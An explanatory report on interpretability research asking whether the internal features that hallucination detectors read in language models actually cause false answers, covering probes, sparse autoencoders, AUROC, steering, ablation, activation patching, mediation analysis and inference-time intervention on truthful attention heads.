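# Whether the Features Used to Detect Hallucination Also Cause It

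## What hallucination detectors read inside a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. Researchers call it hallucination when the text is fluent but false, or fluent but unsupported by the documents in the prompt. Here, a hallucination detector is a rule that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and scores how likely the answer is to be wrong. Many such detectors work well, but the internal quantities they read may help produce the wrong answer or may only appear alongside it. Changing those quantities could prevent the error only if they help produce it. Most of the relevant experiments use open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, whose internals anyone can inspect and edit. The results may not hold for much larger models.

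### One question on its way through a transformer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, handles names it has no facts about. One of their example questions, "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", is about an invented basketball player.

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Gemma 2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and a transformer is a stack of layers that each add something to the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes one layer, with a rescaling step left out, as

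$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention output is in it. Layers only ever add. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions from all the components, which is why researchers can take out one component's share and see what changes.

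Attention heads carry information between positions. A head at the last token of the question compares a "query" from that position with "keys" from that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the corresponding "values" to the stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works within a single position. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix feeds a wide row of units called neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function, and the second matrix writes the result back into the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads to routers and describes the MLPs as where the routed information gains meaning, for example by combining "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one landmark.

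For a real athlete, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), early heads gather the pieces of the name at its last token, MLPs there turn the name into a representation of the athlete's sport, and later heads extract the sport. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that in the older model GPT-2, attention does most of this extraction, when the last position of the prompt attends to the subject. Ferrando and colleagues saw a similar circuit in Gemma 2.

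The model has no birth date to extract for Wilson Brown. At the last position, it still multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. One token ranks highest whether or not the model has extracted a fact. The model is hallucinating if that token starts a date, and abstaining if it starts a phrase such as "Unfortunately, I don't have". The unedited chat version of Gemma abstained on Wilson Brown.

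### What counts as an error

A factual hallucination, such as a made-up birth date, conflicts with real-world facts, while a contextual hallucination conflicts with the text in the prompt and may still be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the example of a passage that gives Google's founding date as 2001. A model that answers 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage. A detector trained on one kind of error may not find the other, because looking up an answer in a passage and recalling a fact are different tasks for the network.

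Papers define and classify hallucination in different ways. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination, which roughly match the factual and contextual kinds. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue against counting every false statement and limit the term to output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. This report's definition compares output with the world, so that answer is an error. The difference matters for detection because the model learned the answer from its training data, so we shouldn't expect a feature that tracks missing knowledge to flag it.

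Abstentions should be counted separately from correct and hallucinated answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge about entities, sorts answers into aligned with the facts, hallucinated and abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave aligned answers 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. The two models had the same breadth of knowledge by this measure, but Llama abstained much more often when it lacked that knowledge. Abstentions can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, reports a hand check of 64 abstentions in which 17.2% contained incorrect or invented claims.

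A feature may predict whether a model answers at all but not which of its answers are wrong. Ferrando and colleagues separated these two questions in their data. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. In a separate search for signs of error, they dropped every refusal and compared correct answers with wrong ones.

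### Turning activations into a score

The commonest detector is a linear probe. A researcher puts many questions to a model, marks each answer as correct or wrong, and saves the residual stream $h$ at one chosen layer and token position. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for wrong answers and near 0 for correct ones, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. What counts is how the probe does on questions it was not fitted to. The choice of position matters too: *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the stream before the answer begins from probes that read it near the answer's end. The probe can be a small neural network instead of a single weight vector, but that seems to buy little. *Hallucination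 Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two on 12 pairings of model and dataset and found almost no difference.

A difference-of-means direction requires no fitting, because it is just the average activation over wrong answers minus the average over correct ones. A new answer's score is the projection of its activation onto this direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) builds directions for known and unknown entities this way. A difference-of-means direction can be quite different from a probe's $w$. A probe is fitted to separate wrong answers from correct ones, so it may put weight on a component that contains no information about errors but cancels noise in another component.

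Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version Ferrando and colleagues used, an encoder computes $a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(hW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, where JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, and a decoder rebuilds $h \approx aW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of non-zero entries in $a$. Each entry corresponds to one SAE latent. The latent's activation measures how strongly it is present on a given input, and its direction, the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is what it contributes to the stream. After training, researchers search the dictionary for latents that are active on, for example, unknown names and inactive on known ones. The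 activation of such a latent can be used directly as a detector, as can the activation of a single MLP neuron.

### AUROC, with six answers

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of correct answers falsely flagged as the flagging threshold changes. The area is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

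Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs, with a 1 wherever the wrong answer scores higher:

| | Correct, 0.7 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Only the order matters, so replacing 0.9 with 50 would not change the AUROC.

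Published values vary widely and come from different kinds of tests. A single latent in Ferrando and colleagues' work reached 0.732 at telling a model's own mistakes from its correct answers. The trained detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reached 0.983 with Mistral-7B on trivia questions, but the wrong answers in that test were synthetic ones written to look plausible, not mistakes the model had made itself.

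### From prediction to cause

A high AUROC invites an inference that seldom appears in full:

1. The feature predicts errors.
2. The model itself computed the feature.
3. Therefore the feature produces errors.

Here, a feature is any internal quantity under test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the term more narrowly, as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, calling something a "hallucination feature" assumes that it is causally relevant to hallucination. The same survey, though, notes that a probe cannot establish that a model uses a property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from "decodable" to "used by the model" among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) treats a representation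 that predicts truth as only a candidate place to intervene.

A detector can work well using features computed by a model other than the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors that read a separate "observer" model while it processes answers that other models wrote from supplied documents. Linear probes on four observers detected contextual hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The observers wrote none of those answers, so their activations cannot have caused the errors.

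Even when the same model did compute the feature, the conclusion doesn't follow, because networks compute many things that a given task doesn't need. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found high probe accuracy for properties that a model did not need for its task. AUROC can't be used to identify such cases, because it depends only on how scores and labels occur together, and very different causal structures can produce the same joint pattern. The six scores above could have come from any of four arrangements, or from a mixture that varies from question to question.

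In one case, the feature causes the error. For example, a feature at the token "Brown" might represent a familiar name and cause later layers to make the model answer when it would otherwise decline. The name Wilson Brown resembles those of many real athletes, so the feature would activate too strongly and the model would give a date. Lowering the feature's activation should then make the model decline.

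Missing knowledge could produce the same scores even if the feature has no effect on the answer. Bang and colleagues list unseen or limited knowledge among the main sources of hallucination. A model that has not stored a birth date may give one that is plausible only on general grounds. The residual stream at "Brown" also lacks the details that would be present for a famous name, and a probe can detect their absence. The feature and the error then have a common cause, and editing the feature would not supply the missing date.

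The feature may instead register an answer that has already been determined. If a detector reads the stream after the model has written "1987", its score may reflect little more than how odd that date looks. The same problem can arise before the first word of the answer, because a feature in layer 20 can follow from an answer that was effectively determined by layer 15. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added hidden states to a strong baseline built from output-side information, and AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. Such small gains would be expected if detectors mostly pick up properties of the answer, but they are weak evidence, since a feature that caused the error would also leave traces in the output.

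The remaining possibility is a warning that no later component uses. Later components respond to some directions in the residual stream and ignore others, so a model could represent that it has no information on Wilson Brown and still output a date. This is close to the case of missing knowledge because the warning has upstream causes, but it differs in that the warning goes unused. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for correct answers. In a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value with 0.739 accuracy on trials where the model had output a wrong one.

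Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked directly for parts of a probe that the model does not use. They decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE latents, then removed groups of these latents while the model judged statements. Removing "shared" latents, which weighed heavily in the probe and also affected the model's output, flipped the model's true-or-false verdict on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many latents were removed. Removing latents that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%, although the probe-only group changed the probe's score far more than the shared group did. On statements not used to select the latents, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% flipped for the shared group and 8.5% for the probe-only group. The model had also been told to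 answer falsely, so the experiment concerns verdicts under a deceptive prompt, not hallucination itself.

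## Predicting, controlling, sufficing and being used

Tiwari and colleagues removed latents from a model and counted how many of its verdicts changed. Raising those latents, or giving them the values they take on a different statement, might have produced different results, because each kind of edit tests a different claim. Che and Li separate four claims about a feature. In the table, a feature's natural range means the values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

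| Claim | Meaning | Usual evidence | Che and Li's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value predicts the behaviour | It separates two groups of inputs during development | It also separates new inputs, with layer, token and labels fixed beforehand |
| Control | Editing the feature, by any amount, changes the behaviour | Steering works at one strength | The predicted effect appears at a value that researchers have measured and compared with the natural range |
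| Sufficiency | Giving the feature its natural value from an input that shows the behaviour reproduces the behaviour in an input that does not | Copying the value in has some effect | The fraction of the natural difference that copying reproduces |
| Use | The model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature's natural value | Taking the value away has some effect | The larger of two fractions, one from removal and one from rescue |

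Association and control are much easier to establish than sufficiency and use. Any working detector shows association. Control allows edits of any size, so a feature can qualify even if the behaviour changes only at values that no real prompt produces. Sufficiency and use concern natural values, and both come in degrees. Che and Li therefore report fractions with 95% intervals and set no pass mark. They treat a low fraction as weak evidence for one claim, since the feature may still have another causal role.

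The claims also depend on which behaviour the researcher measures. A feature might be sufficient to make the model abstain but be unrelated to which of its answers are wrong.

### Editing a running model

Steering, the least precise edit, replaces the residual stream $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ while the model runs, where $d$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ its strength. When Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma with their entity latents, $\alpha$ was roughly twice the length of the residual stream vector. An addition of that size can act through any later component that responds to $d$, including components that the feature's ordinary variation never affects, so steering tests only control.

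Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the researcher must choose what replaces it. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a component's output stays near 5 on every input, setting it to zero is a large and unusual change. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset removes only the variation. A third option is to use the component's output on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both push a model too far from activations it could have. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

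Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing that MLP's output with the saved one, and measures how far the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every MLP shows which ones handle the landmark.

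The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both in English, so swapping activations between them can't show where the model represents the language. A researcher could find that by copying activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum. The same is true for questions about unknown people. If a researcher copies activations from a question about a real athlete into the question about Wilson Brown, the two names differ in spelling, length and everything the model associates with them, as well as in familiarity. Che and Li match known and unknown entities by type of question, which removes only some of these differences.

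Interchange is a narrower form of patching, in which only the candidate feature's value moves from one input to the other. For a direction $v$, the researcher measures the projection $q^\ast$ on the donor input and writes

$$h' = h + \frac{q^\ast - v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

The new vector has the donor's projection on $v$, and its component orthogonal to $v$ is unchanged. An SAE latent is harder to set because the encoder vector that reads it differs from the direction that writes it. For one of the entity latents in Gemma, adding one unit of the latent's direction raises its measured value by only about 0.28, so Che and Li write about 3.5 times the change they want, then run the encoder again to check the resulting value.

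Interchange works in two directions, installation and removal. Installation takes the feature value from an input that shows the behaviour and puts it into one that doesn't. In the running example, it puts an unknown name's value into a question about a known entity. Removal does the reverse.

In downstream rescue, the researcher edits the model at an early layer, changing both the feature and the behaviour, then keeps that edit in place while restoring the feature to its natural value at a later layer. If the behaviour returns, the early edit must have worked at least partly by changing the feature. Che and Li used this method on a known–unknown direction in Gemma 2 2B, editing layer 8 and restoring the direction's value at layer 15.

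### The three fractions

Let $c_1$ be a question about an unknown entity and $c_0$ its match about a known one. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's natural values on them. Write $\bar Y_{ij}$ for the average rate of the behaviour, here abstention, when the model receives question $c_i$ with the feature set to $Z_j$. The first index gives the question and the second gives the source of the feature's value, so $\bar Y_{01}$ is abstention on known entities with the unknown value installed. The natural contrast is the average difference in behaviour with no change to the feature:

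$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_{00}.$$

Installation and removal each account for some fraction of it:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\bar Y_{01} - \bar Y_{00}}{\bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_{00}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_{10}}{\bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_{00}}.$$

For rescue, let $\bar Y_U$ be the average rate on $c_1$ under the upstream edit, and $\bar Y_{U+R}$ the rate once the researcher has also restored the feature. The denominator is now the effect of the upstream edit:

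$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\bar Y_{U+R} - \bar Y_U}{\bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_U}.$$

The sufficiency strength is $\rho_{\text{install}}$, and the use strength is the larger of $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ and $\rho_{\text{rescue}}$. Che and Li run the tests only when the 95% interval for $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ excludes zero, because dividing by a contrast close to zero would make the fractions meaningless.

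All the percentages in this example are invented:

| Run | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Known entities, unedited | 20% |
| Known entities, unknown value installed | 25% |
| Unknown entities, unedited | 60% |
| Unknown entities, known value written in (removal) | 50% |
| Unknown entities, upstream edit | 30% |
| Unknown entities, upstream edit, feature restored | 36% |

The natural contrast is 60 − 20 = 40 points. Installation changes abstention by 5 points, so $\rho_{\text{install}}$ = 5/40 = 0.125. Removal changes it by 10, so $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ = 10/40 = 0.25. The upstream edit lowers abstention by 30 points and restoring the feature recovers 6 of them, so $\rho_{\text{rescue}}$ = 6/30 = 0.20. The feature's sufficiency strength is 0.125 and its use strength is 0.25.

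Suppose steering with the same feature also raises abstention on unknown entities from 60% to 95%. At natural values, installing the feature still accounts for only 5 of the 40 points, and removing it accounts for 10. A paper that reported only the steering result could easily present the feature as the model's mechanism for abstaining. Che and Li found a broadly similar gap for published entity latents in Gemma.

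### When either component is enough, and when both are needed

In the invented example, removal has twice the effect of installation. Such disagreements need not come from noise, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two tiny circuits. In each, two components, A and B, feed a third, C. Suppose that A and B both switch on for unknown names and that the model abstains when C is on. C switches on if either A or B is on in an OR circuit, but only if both are on in an AND circuit.

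The table gives the three fractions for A alone. For rescue, the upstream edit switches off both A and B, and the researcher then restores A.

| Circuit | Install A | Remove A | Restore A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (both are needed) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, removing A doesn't turn C off because B keeps it on. Someone who only removed components one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither A nor B. In the AND circuit, installing A in a question about a known entity doesn't turn C on because B is still off. Someone who only installed components one at a time would miss both.

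Real transformers contain both patterns. Backup attention heads that can do the same job behave like an OR circuit, and a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND circuit. Che and Li define use strength as the larger of two fractions because removal misses A in the OR circuit and rescue misses it in the AND circuit.

It is debatable whether rescue measures use. Heimersheim and Nanda class restoring a clean activation in a disturbed run as a test of sufficiency. Che and Li count it as a test of use because the upstream edit would have failed, or partly failed, if the feature had kept its value. That holds in the OR circuit, where the edit stops the model from abstaining only because it switches A off along with B. But an upstream edit could be so thorough that it turns the question about the unknown entity into its known match in every respect. Restoring the feature would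 then be the same operation as installing it, so rescue would test only sufficiency. Rescue is more informative when the upstream edit is narrow.

The way researchers measure the behaviour can produce the same disagreements even when the components' effects add up. Suppose A and B each contribute one unit toward abstaining, and the model abstains when the total passes a threshold. They behave like an OR circuit if the threshold is 0.5 and like an AND circuit if it is 1.5. Counting abstentions hides the individual contributions, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a continuous measure, usually the difference between the logits of two competing answers. They note that adding 2 to a logit may raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Abstention is hard to reduce to one pair of tokens, though, because a model can word it in many ways, and studies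 of it often count whole responses.

### Mediation analysis and the two directions

Installation and removal have older counterparts in causal mediation analysis, which researchers developed for problems such as drug trials. A drug may help a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated individual neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators.

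Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. This change is the total effect. To measure the natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave one neuron or head the value it takes with "man", which is installation. To measure the natural direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its "nurse" value, which is the run that removal uses.

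The effect of removal is therefore the total effect minus the direct effect, while the effect of installation is the indirect effect. The two agree exactly when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the invented example, the direct effect is 50 − 20 = 30 points and the indirect effect is 5, so they add up to 35, but the total effect is 40. In the OR circuit, the direct and indirect effects each equal the whole contrast, so their sum is twice the total. In the AND circuit, both are zero.

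Vig and colleagues found that the parts roughly summed to the total for gender bias, which they called surprising in a nonlinear network. They also found that changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Neither result necessarily holds for hallucination. For instance, installing and removing Che and Li's known–unknown directions in Llama and Gemma gave very different fractions.

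### Random edits as a baseline

Any large edit may damage a model, even if it changes nothing relevant. Researchers therefore need to compare its effect with that of an equally large but arbitrary edit. Work on BERT, an older language model, shows how much this comparison can matter.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information by erasing it. The method fits a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deletes the directions the probe reads, and repeats with a new probe until none does clearly better than guessing the most common label. If BERT then predicts words less accurately, it may have been using the property. Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for guessing. But erasing that information gave no evidence that BERT used it, since word accuracy was 94.21% afterward, marginally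 above the original 94.00%. The paper also found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much erasure hurt BERT's predictions, though with only six properties a correlation would have been hard to detect.

Erasing dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relations between words, required deleting 738 directions and cut word accuracy from 94.12% to 7.05%. Deleting 738 random directions caused nearly all of the same drop, cutting accuracy to 12.31%. The evidence for coarse part-of-speech labels was stronger. Erasing them required deleting 264 directions and cut accuracy to 61.92%, while deleting 264 random directions cut it only to 89.65%.

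In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests, and in two of them random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion. They then tried a method that deletes less, removing one difference-of-means direction per label, or 41 directions for the dependency labels. This lowered accuracy to 79.49%, compared with 93.98% for 41 random directions. The result still supported the claim that BERT uses dependency information, but the drop was about 15 points instead of about 87.

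Steering in a random direction also affects a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports steering OLMo, an open model, toward or away from one type of story event. At the highest strength, a random direction lowered the measured rate by 7.81 percentage points. The probe's direction raised the rate by 33.88 points relative to that random direction when added, and lowered it by 24.88 when reversed. Subtraction gives changes of about +26 and −33 points relative to no steering, so the choice of baseline determines whether adding or reversing the direction appears to have the larger effect.

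A single random draw may be unrepresentative. In a study of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that some sets of just three random dimensions preserved the original accuracy, while others gave much lower accuracy. A researcher who drew an unusual set could wrongly dismiss a relevant feature. Several draws give a range of results to compare with the targeted edit.

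A random edit should also resemble the targeted one. Deleting ten heads should be compared with deleting ten random heads, preferably from similar layers, and steering should be compared with adding a random vector of equal length. SAE latents differ in how often they are active, so a random set of rarely active ones would make almost any selected set look important. Che and Li matched random sets to a group of grammar features by number and by how often they were active. The natural contrast in the difference between two verb forms was 7.32 logits. The selected group reproduced nearly all of it, while the random sets moved the difference by only 0.28 to 0.65 logits. The selected group's edit was about twice as large as the random ones, but that is unlikely to explain an effect more than ten times greater.

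These comparisons also matter for localization, the claim that a behaviour depends on particular components that many others could not replace. If deleting any ten heads reduces hallucination about as much as deleting the ten that best predict it, the predictive heads may well have a causal effect, but hallucination has not been localized to them.

### What an intervention has to assume

A feature's effect on behaviour is only part of an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. For abstention, the algorithm might have a single intermediate variable for whether the name is familiar, and answer if it is and abstain if it isn't. To test this, a researcher swaps the variable's value between two inputs in the algorithm and swaps the corresponding activations in the network.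 The algorithm describes the network well if their outputs match. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers can measure the match by the proportion of swaps on which the two agree.

Geiger and colleagues unify patching, mediation analysis, ablation and steering under this theory. They are optimistic about it partly because researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with brains or economies. But researchers can make an exact edit and still not know what its effect means.

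Lin and Liu (2026) address that gap in *Position*, where they argue that "validation is not identification". In econometrics, a causal effect is identified if the data and a set of stated assumptions together determine it. They want interpretability papers to state such assumptions too, because a good score on an intervention test is usually compatible with several mechanisms.

The assumptions differ by method. A patching result supports a claim about a particular route through the network only if the patch hasn't activated a normally dormant parallel route. A claim about an SAE latent depends on the dictionary having found the model's own units rather than one of many arbitrary decompositions. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE had no equivalent in a smaller one trained on the same data. If ablating a probe's direction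 has no effect, we can conclude that the model ignores the property only if the property's representation is concentrated in that direction rather than spread across many.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy identifies the effect. The main text should list the assumptions and, for each one, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They audited ten papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but this result is almost uninformative because the coders read only abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would be in the body of a paper. The first audit is better evidence, though one person did the coding and the ten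 papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu say that their position doesn't depend on how common the omission is, and I agree that the logical point holds without the counts.

Lin and Liu also consider the objection, held by some researchers, that interpretability is engineering and an edit that works needs no further justification. They reply that such papers can simply avoid causal language. This seems right for hallucination. A team that wants fewer false answers may need only control, provided the edit doesn't do too much harm elsewhere, but a team that says it has found the source of false answers needs more than control. Another objection is that statements of assumptions would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should learn to tell boilerplate from real statements, which is less convincing.

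Che and Li state several of the assumptions their tests rest on. Their fractions hold only for a particular representation, layer, set of tokens, method of installing the value and measure of behaviour. They also acknowledge that installing a natural feature value doesn't guarantee a natural state. The value comes from one real input and the rest of the residual stream from another, and perhaps no prompt would produce the two together.

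## Attention heads and directions that separate true from false statements

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made a language model answer more truthfully by editing 48 of its 1,024 attention heads as it generated text. This result encouraged the stronger conclusion that the model's truthfulness is located in those heads. Later experiments support that conclusion much less well than they support the claim that editing the heads changes the model's answers.

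### How inference-time intervention works

The method starts from answers already labelled true or false. Li and colleagues took theirs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false answers, which gave 5,918 question–answer pairs. The main model was LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

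First, Li and colleagues ran every pair through the model and saved each head's output at the last token of the answer. They fitted one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes were no more accurate than guessing (50%), but the best, on the 18th head of layer 14, reached 83.3%. A single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top $K$. For each of these, they computed a difference-of-means direction $\theta$, pointing from false answers to true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along it. While the model writes an answer, the method changes the output $o$ of each selected head to

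$$o' = o + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

and the head then adds the result to the residual stream as usual. The same shift applies at every new token. After tuning on a tenth of the questions, Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$.

Two details limit what the method can show about hallucination. The probes classify finished answers supplied by the benchmark, so high accuracy doesn't mean that a head's output predicts the model's own mistakes. Setting $\alpha = 15$ also shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its natural range. Success at that strength is evidence of control, but not of sufficiency or use.

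### What changed on TruthfulQA

A model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to every question. The benchmark's main score therefore multiplies the share of answers judged true by the share judged informative. The table also gives multiple-choice accuracy, which is how often the model assigns the highest probability in a fixed list of answers to a true one. Its other measure is cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

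| Model | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The edit changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked fixed answers. Some of the gain in truthfulness came from giving less informative answers. The informative share of Vicuna's answers, calculated by dividing the first score by the second, fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues found that stronger edits made "I have no comment" more common. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA's main score to 49.5%, while the head edit raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

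The same directions and settings also improved LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy on datasets other than TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions.

A gain from steering could come from the direction, the heads or the token positions, and Huang recommends varying one of these at a time. Li and colleagues did this for the direction. A random direction left LLaMA's main score at 31.2%, close to the unedited 30.5%, so the direction matters. They also tried editing every head, which raised the score to only 35.4%, and took this as a reason to edit a selected few. But neither comparison shows whether 48 other heads would have worked as well, and the claim that truthfulness is localized in particular heads depends on that. Li and colleagues said they did not claim to understand mechanistically what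 the edit does, but they concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play "an outsized role" in processing truthfulness.

### Truthful heads in newer models

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested another way to choose the heads, using eight models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each head, they trained a small network to compress the head's output into a short sequence of codes, then used AUROC to measure how well the codes separate true answers from false ones. Steering the heads with the highest AUROC improved truthfulness by an average of 20% relative to inference-time intervention, and by 81.5% in the best case.

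In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads that REAL selected barely overlapped with the 48 that linear probes selected. This weakens the idea that high probe accuracy shows where a model's truthfulness is located, since an almost separate set of heads can apparently do better. But it doesn't show that REAL found the right location, because REAL also ranks heads by association, using a more flexible detector. REAL also gives higher-ranked heads a larger shift, so the choice of heads may not account for the whole gain.

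In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same heads stand out after further training. They probed heads for a different property, whether an answer agrees with a supplied passage or image, so their results concern contextual errors. Each head's probe accuracy in a base model correlated strongly (about 0.77 to 0.98) with its probe accuracy in image-reading models built from that base. When they probed the two models with different data, the correlation within the Vicuna family was still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and Mistral, which have separate origins, it was only 0.04 to 0.08.

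Choi and colleagues attribute the correlation within families to weights that further training hardly changes. That is plausible, but unchanged weights would preserve a head that merely correlates with truth as readily as one that helps cause truthful answers. They read the low correlation with Mistral as a sign that independently trained models don't share truthful heads. This seems too strong, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The 18th head in one model need not correspond to the 18th head in the other, so the correlation could be near zero even if both models had heads that did the same job.

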